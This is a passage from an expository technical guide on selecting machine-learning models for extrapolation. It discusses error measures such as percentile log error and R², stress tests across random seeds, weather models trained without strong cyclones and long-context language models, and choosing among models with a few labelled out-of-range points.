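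The number of grid points also grows exponentially with the number of inputs. A grid with 21 values for each of ten inputs has about 17 trillion points. Placing the points more cleverly may not help much. *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning via Sampling Complexity bounds* (2021) shows that an even grid is close to optimal for one broad class of functions.

### A percentile instead of the maximum

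Janssen and colleagues used the 99th percentile of the log error, rather than its maximum, to tune their astrochemistry surrogates. The table compares two of their network types on two datasets of gas clouds. The radiation and the share of heavy elements are fixed in one dataset and vary in the other. All values are log errors.

| Measure | Fixed: MultiONet | Fixed: fully connected | Varied: MultiONet | Varied: fully connected |
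|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.034 | 0.035 | 0.121 | 0.244 |
| 99th percentile | 0.326 | 0.384 | 0.831 | 2.80 |
| Maximum | 6.36 | 4.33 | 9.43 | 16.9 |
| Mean, predictions reused as inputs | 0.187 | 0.246 | 0.938 | 0.441 |

On the fixed dataset, 99% of MultiONet's predictions were within a factor of about two of the truth, but its worst prediction was off by a factor of more than two million. The fully connected network had a smaller maximum error, though its mean and 99th-percentile errors were slightly larger. Janssen and colleagues consider the maximum too unstable for comparing models. They also argue that minimizing it focuses on rare failures instead of the great majority of predictions.

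Their third reason is that a simulation can tolerate rare failures if it can detect them. They trained five copies of each network and used disagreement between the copies as a warning. For these two network types, sending the least certain 20% of predictions to the slow, exact solver would have caught more than 80% of the errors above the 99th percentile. Without such a fallback, this argument for ignoring the worst 1% does not apply. They call the 99th percentile a pragmatic choice and say the application should ideally set the threshold.

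The last row of the table shows each network's error when its predictions became its next inputs. On both datasets, the network with the smaller maximum had the larger error in this test. The 99th percentile picked the better network on the fixed dataset but not on the varied one. Janssen and colleagues suspect that reusing predictions gives the networks inputs outside their training data. No summary of one-step errors on ordinary test data would reliably reveal this, so it makes sense to choose a model for repeated use by measuring its error when it runs on its own predictions.

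### Why R² misleads on narrow test sets

R² compares a model's squared error with the spread of the test targets:

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)²/Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²,

where ȳ is the average test target. A perfect model scores 1, and always predicting ȳ scores 0. There is no lower limit. When the test set contains only the highest targets, they may all be close together. The denominator is then tiny, and R² can be hugely negative even if the errors are moderate.

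Fu, Omee and Hu (2024), in *Physical Encoding Improves OOD Performance in Deep Learning Materials Property Prediction*, trained networks on materials with lower values of a property and tested them on those with the highest. For the bulk modulus, which measures resistance to compression, one network had an R² of 0.61 in range and −133 out of range. Its root mean square error rose by a factor of four, from 0.178 to 0.710. Dividing each error by √(1 − R²) gives the standard deviation of the test targets, which fell from 0.283 to 0.061. The mean squared error therefore rose 16-fold while the target variance fell 21-fold, so their ratio, 1 − R², rose about 340-fold.

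The opposite happened for elastic anisotropy, which measures how much a crystal's stiffness depends on direction. The root mean square error rose from 0.6 to 43.7, but the out-of-range R² was −0.06, which looks far better than −133. The targets in that test set were so spread out that the error was only slightly larger than their standard deviation.

On a single test set, R² ranks the candidates in the same order as squared error. It causes problems only when analysts compare or average it across test sets. Suppose two test sets have target variances of 1 and 0.01. One model has a mean squared error of 0.1 on both, and another has 0.9 on the first and 0.05 on the second. The first model has the lower average squared error, 0.1 compared with 0.475, but the second has the higher average R², −1.95 compared with −4.05.

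*Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* uses R² to compare results across its many test groups because R² has no units, but also reports mean absolute error. It shows that predictions can be useful even when R² is low. One network consistently overestimated the energies of hydrogen and oxygen compounds, which lowered R², but its predictions still had correlations of 0.7 and 0.9 with the true values, so it could still help rank those materials. By contrast, the networks that made near-constant predictions on the Amylase task had a low squared error but could not rank variants.

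Changing the denominator of R² helps only if the new one is sensible. *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain* (2021) divides by the variance of the full dataset, which makes scores on different test sets comparable. Drug researchers sometimes replace ȳ, the average test target, with the average training target. *Chemometric QSAR Modeling and In Silico Design of Antioxidant NO Donor Phenols* points out that this score rises as the test targets move further from the training average. Suppose the test targets average 10 above the training average, with a standard deviation of 1, and the model is wrong by 3 on every test input. The usual R² is −8, but the version using the training average is 0.91.

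### Which outputs count

When models predict many quantities at once, the weight given to each quantity can determine which model has the lowest error. Bisht and Agarwal (2026), in *The Metric Picks the Winner*, predicted how drugs change the activity of 12,995 genes in one type of human cell. They had data on 14,026 compounds and tested each model on compounds with unfamiliar scaffolds. At first they used a squared error that gave less weight to genes whose activity varies a lot. They later obtained the official weights of a prediction contest, which give more weight to the genes that each drug changes most.

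| Model | First measure (rank) | Contest measure (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.1113 (2) | 0.4977 (1) |
| Neural network with similarity data | 0.1123 (3) | 0.5008 (2) |
| Average of similar compounds | 0.1166 (6) | 0.5105 (3) |
| Linear, chemical descriptors | 0.1128 (4) | 0.5109 (4) |
| Linear, structural fingerprints | 0.1100 (1) | 0.5126 (5) |
| Average response to all drugs | 0.1155 (5) | 0.5390 (6) |

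The linear model on fingerprints fell from first to fifth. Bisht and Agarwal explain that its predictions stay close to the average response, which scores well on the first measure, while the neural networks capture more of each drug's particular effect. The rank correlation between the two rankings is 0.2, and the neural networks were already second and third on the first measure, so Bisht and Agarwal overstate the change when they describe the rankings as almost reversed.

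Choosing the linear model would have given a contest error 0.015 higher than the best model's, with about 64% of that model's improvement over the average response. This was a hackathon project, and the neural networks' contest scores come from only two of the five data splits. But the second-placed network's lead over the linear model was consistent across 5,611 test compounds.

The number of outputs scored can also affect how closely two measures agree when ranking models. *A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models* (2026) ranked models by two measures of how well a model identifies the genes that respond to a change in the cell. The rank correlation between the two was 0.83 when the score covered 50 genes and 0.03 when it covered 4,000. For squared error and ordinary correlation, the rank correlation fell only from 0.77 to 0.66.

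### Measures to report together

Before looking at the results, the analyst should decide which error measure to use for selecting the model, because otherwise it is easy to pick one that favours a preferred candidate. The model's intended use usually determines the measure.

| Use of the predictions | Measure for choosing |
|---|---|
| Cost proportional to the size of the error | mean absolute error |
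| Hard tolerance | share of points within it |
| Repeated use in a simulation | error in the simulation's final result |
| Search for the best design | true value of the designs the model picks |
| Values over many powers of ten | mean or percentile log error |

The mean absolute error, a tail percentile and the maximum error are also worth reporting for every candidate, along with the number of test points and the input where the maximum occurred. The average signed error shows whether the model consistently predicts too high or too low, a bias that a simple correction may fix. R² should be reported with the root mean square error and the standard deviation of the test targets.

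A high percentile also needs enough test data to be stable. With 100 test points, the 99th percentile is the second-largest error, so it is almost as unstable as the maximum. With 1,000 points, ten errors lie above it, so it is more stable. Out-of-range test sets are often small, so the 90th percentile is often a safer choice.

If the mean and the maximum favour different candidates, the analyst should look at the points with the largest errors. If a label is wrong, the analyst can correct it and recalculate both measures. If the large errors are real and lie in one region, such as the highest speeds in the jet-engine example, the model with the lower mean error may still be the right choice everywhere else.

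## What do stress tests add, and how should their results be read?

An extrapolation split can test a model only on conditions that already occur in the data. A stress test starts from a requirement, such as "the diagnosis should not depend on which camera took the picture", and the analyst builds or collects inputs to check whether the model meets it. These inputs may come from outside the original dataset, and some may lie inside the training range.

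*Harnessing artificial intelligence for enhanced veterinary diagnostics* notes that there is no consensus on what stress testing includes. For D'Amour and colleagues, stress testing requires an explicit statement of how the model should behave, which they call a contract, and a test that could prove the statement false. They also count separate scores for subgroups, such as patients with different skin types, as stress tests.

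### From a requirement to a test

Some stress tests make the inputs worse in steps. ImageNet-C adds pixelation, blur or simulated snow to ImageNet's validation photographs at five levels of severity. A model's accuracy should fall slowly as the pictures get worse.

Other tests change something that should not affect the answer. D'Amour and colleagues examined 15 models that use hospital records to predict kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead. They shifted the times in each patient's record by a fixed amount and removed blood tests that weren't directly relevant to the diagnosis. The models scored similarly on the original records, but on the altered ones their scores were lower and further apart. After the changes, two models that differed only in their random seed reversed their decisions, mostly on different cases. A model trained without the time of day did just as well on held-out data,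 so a model can avoid relying on it without losing in-range accuracy.

Theory sometimes gives the right answer at a limit. For example, a metal has no strength at its melting point. Suppose alloy A from the earlier example melts at 1,400 °C. The neighbour model, which copies the nearest measurement, predicts a strength of 140 megapascals there. The joint formula, fitted to all twelve measurements, predicts about −59. Both models fail, but the test is 1,000 degrees beyond the data, so it is weak evidence of which model is better at 500 °C. A limit is more useful for choosing a model when it lies close to the conditions of use.

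The last common kind of stress test uses rare extremes, such as the hottest days or the strongest storms. If there are too few real ones, researchers can construct more. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) started with Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. They made small changes to its initial conditions until a weather model produced a storm that turned west into the United States, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012. The altered conditions have no observed outcome, so the "right answer" also has to come from a model.

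### Models that differ only in their random seed

The usual starting point is a 2020 study by D'Amour and colleagues, who trained many copies of the same model on the same data. They changed little except the random seed, which sets things like the starting weights. They then checked whether copies with nearly equal held-out accuracy also performed equally well on stress tests.

For images, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network, on ImageNet. They also made 30 copies of BiT, a larger network pretrained on a much bigger collection of images. The BiT copies differed only in the final stage of training. The table gives average accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets. The corrupted images have the highest severity of corruption. ObjectNet contains photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings and positions.

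| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, held-out | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| Contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Pixelation | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied about 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. If their accuracies are normally distributed, the best and worst of the 50 would typically differ by about 11 percentage points. Held-out accuracy was no help in picking the best copies for corrupted images, because none of its correlations with accuracy on those images was distinguishable from zero. High accuracy on one type of corruption didn't reliably predict high accuracy on another either.

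By contrast, the brightness test lowered the accuracy of every ResNet-50 copy by almost the same amount, about 15 points, so it gives little reason to prefer one copy over another.

The medical example was a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies on images from four types of camera and tested them on a fifth. The copies' AUCs varied more on the new camera than on the standard test set. The new camera had only 287 images and the standard set had 3,712, but a statistical test suggested that the smaller sample did not explain the difference (p = 0.007). Two of the copies assigned similar probabilities of disease on the familiar cameras but clearly different ones on the new camera.

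Their largest comparison used 1,000 linear models that predict eye pressure from genes. The models used different but closely correlated genetic markers and did about equally well on British patients. The rank correlation between their errors on British and non-British patients was only 0.135.

Later work supports the main finding and makes it more precise. The spread between copies on a test set combines real differences in quality with luck on that particular set of images. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) separated the two using 1,000 copies of ResNet-18. The standard deviation from real differences was 0.034 percentage points on ImageNet and 0.257 on ImageNet-Sketch, which has a shifted distribution. Picking the best seed on ordinary held-out data therefore mostly means picking the luckiest one. The differences under the shift are larger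 and real, though Jordan could not explain why they appear.

A recent medical result follows the same pattern. In *A Modular Diabetic Retinopathy Analysis Framework for Lesion Segmentation and Severity Grading*, Boumeshed, Cherfa and colleagues (2026) trained a retinal grading model with four random seeds and measured its agreement with experts by kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement by chance. Kappa ranged from 0.873 to 0.893 on test images from the original source, but averaged 0.410 on images from another source, with a standard deviation of 0.057.

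Variation between random seeds makes comparisons based on one training run per design unreliable. *Detector-Stage Failures Account for Most of the Increase in the External Deficit* compares two systems that outline brain tumours. On scans from Africa, changing only one component's seed affected the results for the tumour core as much as switching systems did, but it affected the results for the whole tumour far less than switching did. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) uses simulations to show that variation between seeds raises the amount of evidence needed to call one medical-imaging model better than another. Analysts choosing between designs should therefore test several seeds of each, and those choosing a finished model should test the exact copy that people will use.

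### Removing the strongest storms from training

Weather records allow a more controlled test. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) retrained the AI model FourCastNet in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* A "gray swan" is a physically possible event that is missing from the record. FourCastNet predicts the state of the atmosphere in six-hour steps, using each prediction to make the next.

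They made five training sets from weather data for 1979 to 2015. The first was complete. The second left out every sample in which air pressure at sea level fell below 988 hectopascals anywhere in the tropics. Stronger storms have lower pressure, so this removed roughly all Category 3 to 5 cyclones, along with 25% of the data. The third left out the same number of samples at random but kept the strong cyclones. The last two left out strong cyclones in only one region each, the Western Pacific or the North Atlantic. They trained five copies of the model on each set and tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, which they defined by a pressure below 970 hectopascals.

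The models trained without strong cyclones failed badly. Their forecast pressures barely went below 980 hectopascals, and when a forecast began with a storm already stronger than any tropical cyclone in training, they predicted it would weaken. Nothing in the output indicated that the forecast was wrong. The models trained on the randomly reduced data did about as well as those trained on everything, so having less data did not cause the failure.

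Ordinary scores would not have revealed the problem, because all three groups had similar errors for global weather, tropical weather and weak cyclones, and predicted storm paths with similar accuracy.

The training data still contained equally low pressures outside the tropics, where storms form differently and low pressure often occurs without strong winds, but those storms didn't help. Strong tropical cyclones from another ocean did help. Models trained without strong storms from one ocean basin still predicted that the test storms there would intensify, often to pressures well below 970 hectopascals. For 3 of the 13 Western Pacific storms, the model trained without strong Pacific storms did about as well as the model trained on everything. So whether a storm is within the training range depends on how it works physically as well as on its pressure.

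Sun and colleagues tested only one model but expect others to have the same limitation. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tests three newer AI models on 178 tropical cyclones. The two in operational use outperformed the leading physics-based ensemble, and their advantage was larger near cyclones than over the whole globe. But these models learned from records that include strong cyclones, so the result shows how useful they are now, not whether they could have extrapolated from weak storms.

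A storm's path can also be unusual. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that the AI model Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone tracks better than physics-based models overall, but did worse on rare sudden turns.

### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, collected all the cases in 2018 and 2020 in which a place on land broke its record from 1979 to 2017 for that calendar month. Almost all the AI models had trained on that period. They found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records for 2020, although one heatwave can break records at many neighbouring points.

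Across all weather in 2020, most of the AI models had lower errors than HRES, the main physics-based forecast of the European weather centre ECMWF. But on record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had lower errors than every AI model at almost all forecast lengths. The AI models underestimated how extreme these records were, and their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the record was broken. For cold records, HRES's error stayed nearly constant however large the margin.

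Choosing test cases by their outcomes can favour a model that forecasts too many extremes. Suppose the evidence on certain days points to an 80% chance of 35 °C and a 20% chance of a record 41 °C. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the mean, 36.2 °C. Its root mean square error over all such days is 2.4 °C, but on the record days it is 4.8 °C too low. A model that always forecasts 41 °C has no error on the record days, but its root mean square error over all the days is 5.4 °C.

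To address this problem, Zhang and colleagues also counted false alarms and ran a separate test on days when the forecasts themselves exceeded the record. HRES still did better. But Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, object that AI models trained on squared error predict the mean of the possible outcomes, while HRES simulates one possible course of the weather, which need not be near the mean. A forecast of the mean would also fall further short on larger records, so the rising error does not by itself prove that the models can't extrapolate.

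Wessel and colleagues therefore compared ensembles, sets of forecasts that together give a probability for each outcome. They tested two AI ensembles on the heat of 2022 against raw and statistically corrected versions of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. Their main measure was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the record was broken and 0 if it wasn't.

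| Ensemble | Brier score for records, 3 days ahead | Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| WeatherNext 2 (AI) | 24% better than raw physics | 9–17% |
| WeatherGen (AI) | 21% better | 11–21% |
| Physics, corrected | 14% better | 9–16% |
| Physics, raw | baseline | 39–45% |

The result depends partly on which data are treated as the truth. ECMWF has two reconstructions of the weather of 2022. One contains 622,799 heat records and the other 795,818, but only 317,268 appear in both. The table uses the second, which resembles the data used to fine-tune the AI models. When scored against the first, the raw physics ensemble had the better Brier score for records three days ahead. When scored against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, the AI ensembles again did better, by 7% and 10% at three days.

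The ensemble comparison is the better guide for deciding when to warn people about record heat, because warnings depend on probabilities. But it covers only one year and doesn't include cold or wind. Wessel and colleagues don't rule out that AI models extrapolate poorly, but they claim that any such weakness does not currently make the AI ensembles worse than the physics-based one at forecasting record heat. Zhang's group is now testing probabilistic AI models too, according to Physics World.

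### Language models on longer texts

Testing a language model on texts longer than those it was trained on is easier to control, because the tester can choose the exact length. *Two Principles for Autoregressive Language Modeling* (2026) trains models on texts of about 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words). In the test, the model must retrieve a piece of information hidden in a text. The test covers 15 text lengths, from about 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, and 11 positions for the information, with ten examples of each combination.

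One of the three models did well at 4,000 tokens but had clear failures at other lengths, including 3,000. Testing only at 4,000 tokens would have suggested that it could handle anything shorter. The paper suggests the model may still have relied partly on fixed positions in the text, but the test does not establish the cause.

Another test separated models more clearly. *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (2026) also trains on 2,000 tokens and tests retrieval at lengths of up to 16,000. One model kept working well beyond its training length, one got steadily worse, and one collapsed after 4,000 tokens.

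Related training examples can help here, as strong storms from another ocean did for FourCastNet. *Extrapolation by Association* (2025) trained a model on short examples of one task and longer examples of a related one. The model could then do the first task at the longer length, which it could not do when trained on that task alone. Results can also depend on the random seed. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) found that scores on such tests can fall into two separate groups, with some seeds succeeding and others failing. The average over seeds could then lie between the groups and match none of the trained models.

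### What a pass or a failure means

Passing a stress test is evidence that one trained model meets one requirement on inputs like those in the test, but it is weak evidence about other requirements. D'Amour and colleagues tested 100 copies of a language model on spelling errors, negation, numerical reasoning and similar difficulties, and most correlations between scores on different kinds of test were weak.

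Looking at how a model passed also helps. A few forecasts by the FourCastNet models trained without strong cyclones did reach 970 hectopascals, but Sun and colleagues found that these simulations had become numerically unstable and were about to break down. A score based only on the lowest pressure would have counted them as successes.

A failure can come from the model, the preparation of the inputs, or the reference answers. Boumeshed and colleagues found a mistake in how they had prepared their inputs. Their training images had gone through a contrast-enhancing step, but an early version of their code skipped it for the external images. The omission lowered the same trained model's kappa from 0.455 to 0.326. Most of the fall from 0.873 remained after they corrected the mistake, so the model did have a problem with the new images, but the first test exaggerated it.

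A stress test that reveals a real flaw may not help an analyst choose between models. In a tropical cyclone, the pressure and the wind should approximately balance. Sun and colleagues found that this balance broke down near the centre of the storm in forecasts from models trained without strong cyclones, and at least as much in forecasts from models trained on all the data. Yet the models trained on all the data forecast the strength of the storms far better.

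Unrealistic inputs can also make a good model look bad. In the kidney test, D'Amour and colleagues assumed that the time of day and the choice of blood tests mostly reflect hospital routine, but they acknowledge that kidney function varies during the day and that the other blood tests contain real medical information. If altering these inputs changes a model's prediction, the change may therefore be partly justified. Before rejecting a model based on altered inputs, it makes sense to ask a specialist whether such cases could occur and whether the right answer would stay the same.

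If the analyst uses one of the candidate models to construct a storm and supply the answer, that model has an unfair advantage. The answer should come from a model outside the comparison, preferably one based on physics.

### Severity curves

A severity curve plots error at each level of difficulty, and it can show a reversal in how models rank that a single score hides. Here are invented error rates, in percent, for two image classifiers.

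| Level of blur | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 9 | 30 | 9 |
| Classifier B | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 8 |

B has the lower average error, but A is better at every level except the last. The average gives each level equal weight, which rarely matches real use. If 90% of the images in deployment are sharp and 2% fall at each level of blur, A's error rate is 2.8% and B's is 5.4%. If the classifier is for a camera that often produces very blurred pictures, B is the better choice. An analyst can use the curve to make this calculation for any mix of conditions.

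A stress test also shows whether a model gets worse gradually or fails suddenly. A gradual decline gives some basis for guessing the error slightly beyond the tested levels. A sudden failure, such as the language model's collapse after 4,000 tokens, gives a limit beyond which nobody should use the model. The levels need to be close together, as the failure at 3,000 tokens shows.

### Using the same suite repeatedly

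A suite of stress tests becomes weaker evidence when people keep using it to tune their models. Suppose 20 candidates all have a true accuracy of 80%, and the suite has 400 cases. Each measured accuracy has a standard error of 2 percentage points, so if the errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 83.7% on average. On a new suite, that model's expected score is 80%.

Jordan tested this on networks trained with different random seeds. After full training on CIFAR-10, the quarter of the networks that did best on one half of the test images were only 0.02 percentage points better than average on the other half. Stress-test results can also fail to carry over from one test set to another. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) measures how often a network's answer provably stays the same under small changes to the input. For handwritten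 digits, seeds that did well on one test set also did well on a second, but for images of frost on Mars, the correlation between seeds' scores on the two sets was as low as 0.31.

Repeated tuning can also improve a stress test score without making the model meet the requirement the test was meant to check. A developer who adds pixelated images to the training data will probably improve the pixelation score, but the model may still fail on images from a cheap camera with some other defect. The pixelation score is then no longer a good measure of how the model handles poor image quality in general.

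D'Amour and colleagues recommend getting better at building tests for each application instead of settling on standard benchmarks. The analyst can tune on some of the tests and keep others back, as with validation and test data. The tests kept back can include at least one kind of change that no candidate has trained on. If the final tests lead to further changes to the model, the next version needs new final tests.

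## Does it help to choose with a few labelled out-of-range points?

An analyst can sometimes get a few labelled examples from the new range, for instance by paying for 40 extra measurements. Using them to choose a model can cut out-of-range error by a factor of ten or more, provided that at least one candidate extrapolates well and the examples represent the new conditions. If the examples cover only a small part of those conditions, choosing by ordinary held-out error can work better.

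### Choosing a formula with 40 points

Sahoo, Lampert and Martius (2018) ran an early direct test of this idea in *Learning Equations for Extrapolation and Control*. They used equation-learning networks, which are small neural networks whose units calculate parts of ordinary formulas, such as sines, products and, in the last layer, divisions. Training pushes most connection weights to zero, and the analyst can read the remaining ones as a formula. A network that finds the true formula extrapolates well, but one that finds an approximation can fail outside the training range, as x − x³/6 did for sine.

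Each training input lay between −1 and 1. The test points came from the surrounding shell, where inputs range from −2 to 2 and at least one is outside the training range. With four inputs, the shell has 2⁴ − 1 = 15 times the volume of the training region. Sahoo and colleagues varied the number of layers and how strongly training pushed weights toward zero, which gave them more than a hundred candidate models.

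They compared two selection rules. Let v_in be a candidate's error on in-range validation data, s the number of units it uses, and v_out its error on 40 labelled points from the shell. They rescaled each quantity to lie between 0 and 1 across the candidates. The first rule picks the candidate with the smallest value of

0.5·v_in² + 0.5·s²,

which favours simple formulas and needs no labels from the shell. The second rule replaces simplicity with out-of-range error:

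0.5·v_in² + 0.5·v_out².

The table gives root mean square errors in the shell for eight randomly generated formulas. Each entry is the median of ten runs, with the worst run in brackets.

| Formula | In-range error and simplicity | In-range error and 40 shell points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 (0.39) | 0.02 (0.02) |
| 2 | 0.14 (0.14) | 0.04 (0.11) |
| 3 | 0.76 (2.05) | 0.52 (0.82) |
| 4 | 0.01 (0.01) | 0.01 (0.01) |
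| 5 | 0.51 (1.23) | 0.46 (0.55) |
| 6 | 0.08 (4.65) | 0.02 (0.06) |
| 7 | 0.01 (0.01) | 0.01 (0.01) |
| 8 | 0.03 (1.64) | 0.03 (0.52) |

The 40 points made a large difference on formulas 1 and 2. On the easiest formulas, 4 and 7, the first rule already chose a good network, so there was nothing to gain. The medians understate the benefit on formula 6, where the error in the worst run fell from 4.65 to 0.06. The points also helped Eureqa, a program that searches for formulas by simulated evolution. Eureqa's median error fell from 0.85 to 0.18 on the hardest of the formulas written by hand.

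The results may be slightly optimistic, because Sahoo and colleagues set the weights in both rules by trying different values on the same datasets. The networks also had some information about the shell under both rules, because training used unlabelled inputs from the whole test region to discourage extreme outputs there.

### When no candidate extrapolates

Sahoo and colleagues also tested ordinary neural networks and support vector regression with a radial kernel. Neither method has a comparable measure of simplicity, so the first rule used in-range error alone. On formula 3, choosing with the 40 points reduced the error of support vector regression from 17.72 to 0.59, but this was still slightly worse than always predicting zero, which had an error of 0.50.

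The ordinary networks still did poorly. Choosing with the 40 points lowered their error on formula 1 from 1.60 to 1.54, and their error stayed at 0.52 or higher on every formula. The selection regret may have been close to zero in these cases, because there was no good candidate to choose.

Changing the candidate models can help when selecting among them can't. *Extrapolation and learning equations* (Martius and Lampert, 2016) introduced the original equation-learning network, which had no division. On one formula, nine out of ten runs found only an approximation that failed outside the training range. The true formula was simpler than the approximations, so the paper's selection rule should have picked it if any network had found it. When Martius and Lampert removed cosine from the building blocks, the networks found the right formula every time.

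A recent comparison shows how much the candidates matter. Garmaev, Gauché and Fink (2026), in *Complex Equation Learner*, let the network's weights be complex numbers during training, which makes division easier to learn. They trained their network and the 2018 version on 128 points with inputs between −2 and 2, then tested both on inputs with absolute values between 2 and 4. For a simple quadratic, the older network had a mean squared error of 0.11 in range and 130 out of range, while the new network's error was below 0.00000001 in both ranges. In-range error would have been enough to choose between these two. Periodic functions remain difficult for the new network, so a task involving them might need another kind of candidate.

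Choosing with out-of-range points can even make the choice worse. It raised the error of support vector regression from 0.34 to 0.39 on one hand-written formula and from 0.91 to 1.28 on another. The rescaling may be one cause, as these invented candidates illustrate.

| Candidate | In-range error | Out-of-range error |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.011 | 0.02 |
| B | 0.010 | 0.27 |
| C | 0.020 | 1,000 |

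C's error is so large that the rescaled out-of-range errors of A and B are 0 and 0.00025. The rule then picks B because of the tiny difference in their in-range errors. It is safer to discard candidates whose in-range error is clearly above the noise, then choose among the rest by out-of-range error alone.

### Why so few points can be enough

Forty labelled points can be enough to identify the right formula, even in a region 15 times the size of the training region, because right and wrong formulas have very different errors there. Suppose the right formula has a root mean square error of 0.02 and a wrong one has 0.27, as in the first row of the results, and that the errors are independent and normally distributed. On a single labelled point, the right formula has the smaller error 95% of the time. With five points, the chance that any of 100 such wrong formulas beats it is about 0.1%.

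Separating similar candidates takes far more points. If the two errors are 0.20 and 0.21, choosing with 40 points picks the better candidate only 62% of the time, and raising this to 95% takes about 1,100 points. But a wrong choice here adds only 0.01 to the error, so the extra labels would rarely be worth collecting.

The calculation assumes that a wrong formula is equally wrong everywhere in the new range. The sine example showed that this may not hold, so the labelled points need to extend as far as the deployment inputs do.

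### Models that either learn the rule or don't

Neural networks built for arithmetic show the same sharp division between success and failure. In *Measuring Arithmetic Extrapolation Performance*, Madsen and Johansen (2019) studied the neural arithmetic logic unit (NALU), a network layer designed to learn exact operations. Their networks had to sum two subsets of 100 input numbers, then add, subtract, multiply or divide the two sums. The numbers were between 1 and 2 in training and between 2 and 6 in the test.

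Madsen and Johansen counted a run as successful if its out-of-range error was below that of a nearly perfect solution, one that is exact except for errors of 0.00001 in the weights used for the sums. They reported the share of successful runs because a few failed runs can dominate an average error. Out of 100 runs with different random seeds, the full NALU succeeded in 14% on addition and in none on multiplication. A simpler unit designed for multiplication and division succeeded in 31% on multiplication, but neither unit succeeded in any run on division.

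An analyst can use these rates to decide how many candidates to train. With a success rate of 31%, the chance that at least one of ten runs succeeds is 1 − 0.69¹⁰, or about 98%, and a few labelled out-of-range points should then be enough to find a successful one. With a rate of 14%, the chance is 78%. For division, labelled points would not have helped, because none of the 100 runs had learned the operation.

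*Neural Arithmetic Units* used the same criterion a year later, but *A Primer for Neural Arithmetic Logic Modules* (2021) found that the field still had no standard way to measure extrapolation.

As with hard tolerances, a perfect score on a few random points can hide rare failures. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) describes an earlier network, the Neural GPU, that multiplied 100-digit decimal numbers with more than 99% accuracy but failed on inputs with long chains of carried digits. The paper's newer models passed tests on numbers made of one repeated digit, which are more likely than random numbers to expose such failures. The procedures these models learned could also be proved exact.

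### Stopping training too early

Each version of a network saved during training is also a candidate. In early stopping, the analyst ends training when validation error stops improving and keeps the best version so far. Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) showed in *The Devil is in the Detail* that this can be a serious mistake when the validation data are in range.

Csordás and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on COGS, a task of translating English sentences into logical formulas. The test sentences differ systematically from the training sentences. An earlier study had checked performance on in-range validation data every 500 steps, stopped training after five checks without improvement, and reached 35% accuracy on the test. When Csordás and colleagues turned off early stopping in that study's code, accuracy rose to 65%, and further changes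 to the model raised it to 81%.

In-range validation could not have guided those changes. Three versions of the model that scaled their inputs differently all had 100% accuracy in range, but 62%, 78% and 80% out of range. A labelled out-of-range validation set would have helped, but COGS doesn't have one, so Csordás and colleagues had to analyse the test set. They recommend that future datasets include separate out-of-range validation and test sets, and suggest making the test set harder.

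These were small models trained from scratch, and the size of the gap may not carry over to large pretrained ones. The result also doesn't prove that out-of-range labels are always necessary, since training for a fixed, long time avoided most of the damage without them. The choice of error measure matters too, because on some of the datasets out-of-range loss and accuracy rose together during training, so choosing the version with the lowest loss would have selected a less accurate one.

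### When a small out-of-range set misleads

In a later study of image recognition, *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) found the opposite of what Csordás and colleagues might have expected. They trained networks to recognize attributes such as shape and colour, then tested them on new combinations of familiar attributes. They compared ways of choosing a version from each training run, including by its accuracy on a random 10% of the training data and by its accuracy on a single combination held out from training.

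Versions chosen by in-range validation had test accuracy on average 9.26 percentage points below the best version in the run, compared with 9.97 points for those chosen using the held-out combination. A weighted mixture of the two scores ranked between them. In-range validation did only 0.71 points better, so the clearer result is that neither method came close to the best version.

The likely problem is that a network's performance on one combination does little to predict its performance on the others. If the held-out combination is a red cube, a network that calls too many objects red will do unusually well on it and badly on most other combinations. In-range validation at least covers every colour and shape, and using it rules out versions that have not trained for long enough.

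More images of the same combination would not solve this. Suppose each version's accuracy varies between combinations with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, independently of the other versions. Even a million images of one combination, such as red cubes, would leave an error of about 10 points in the estimate of a version's average accuracy. With 200 images, 20 from each of ten combinations, the error would be about 4.5 points if accuracy is about 70%.

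This may also explain why Sahoo and colleagues had more success. Their 40 points came from across the extrapolation region, and their candidate models' errors often differed by a factor of ten. The survey *Domain Generalization through Meta-Learning* (2024) also warns that results depend heavily on which group of data the analyst holds out for validation.

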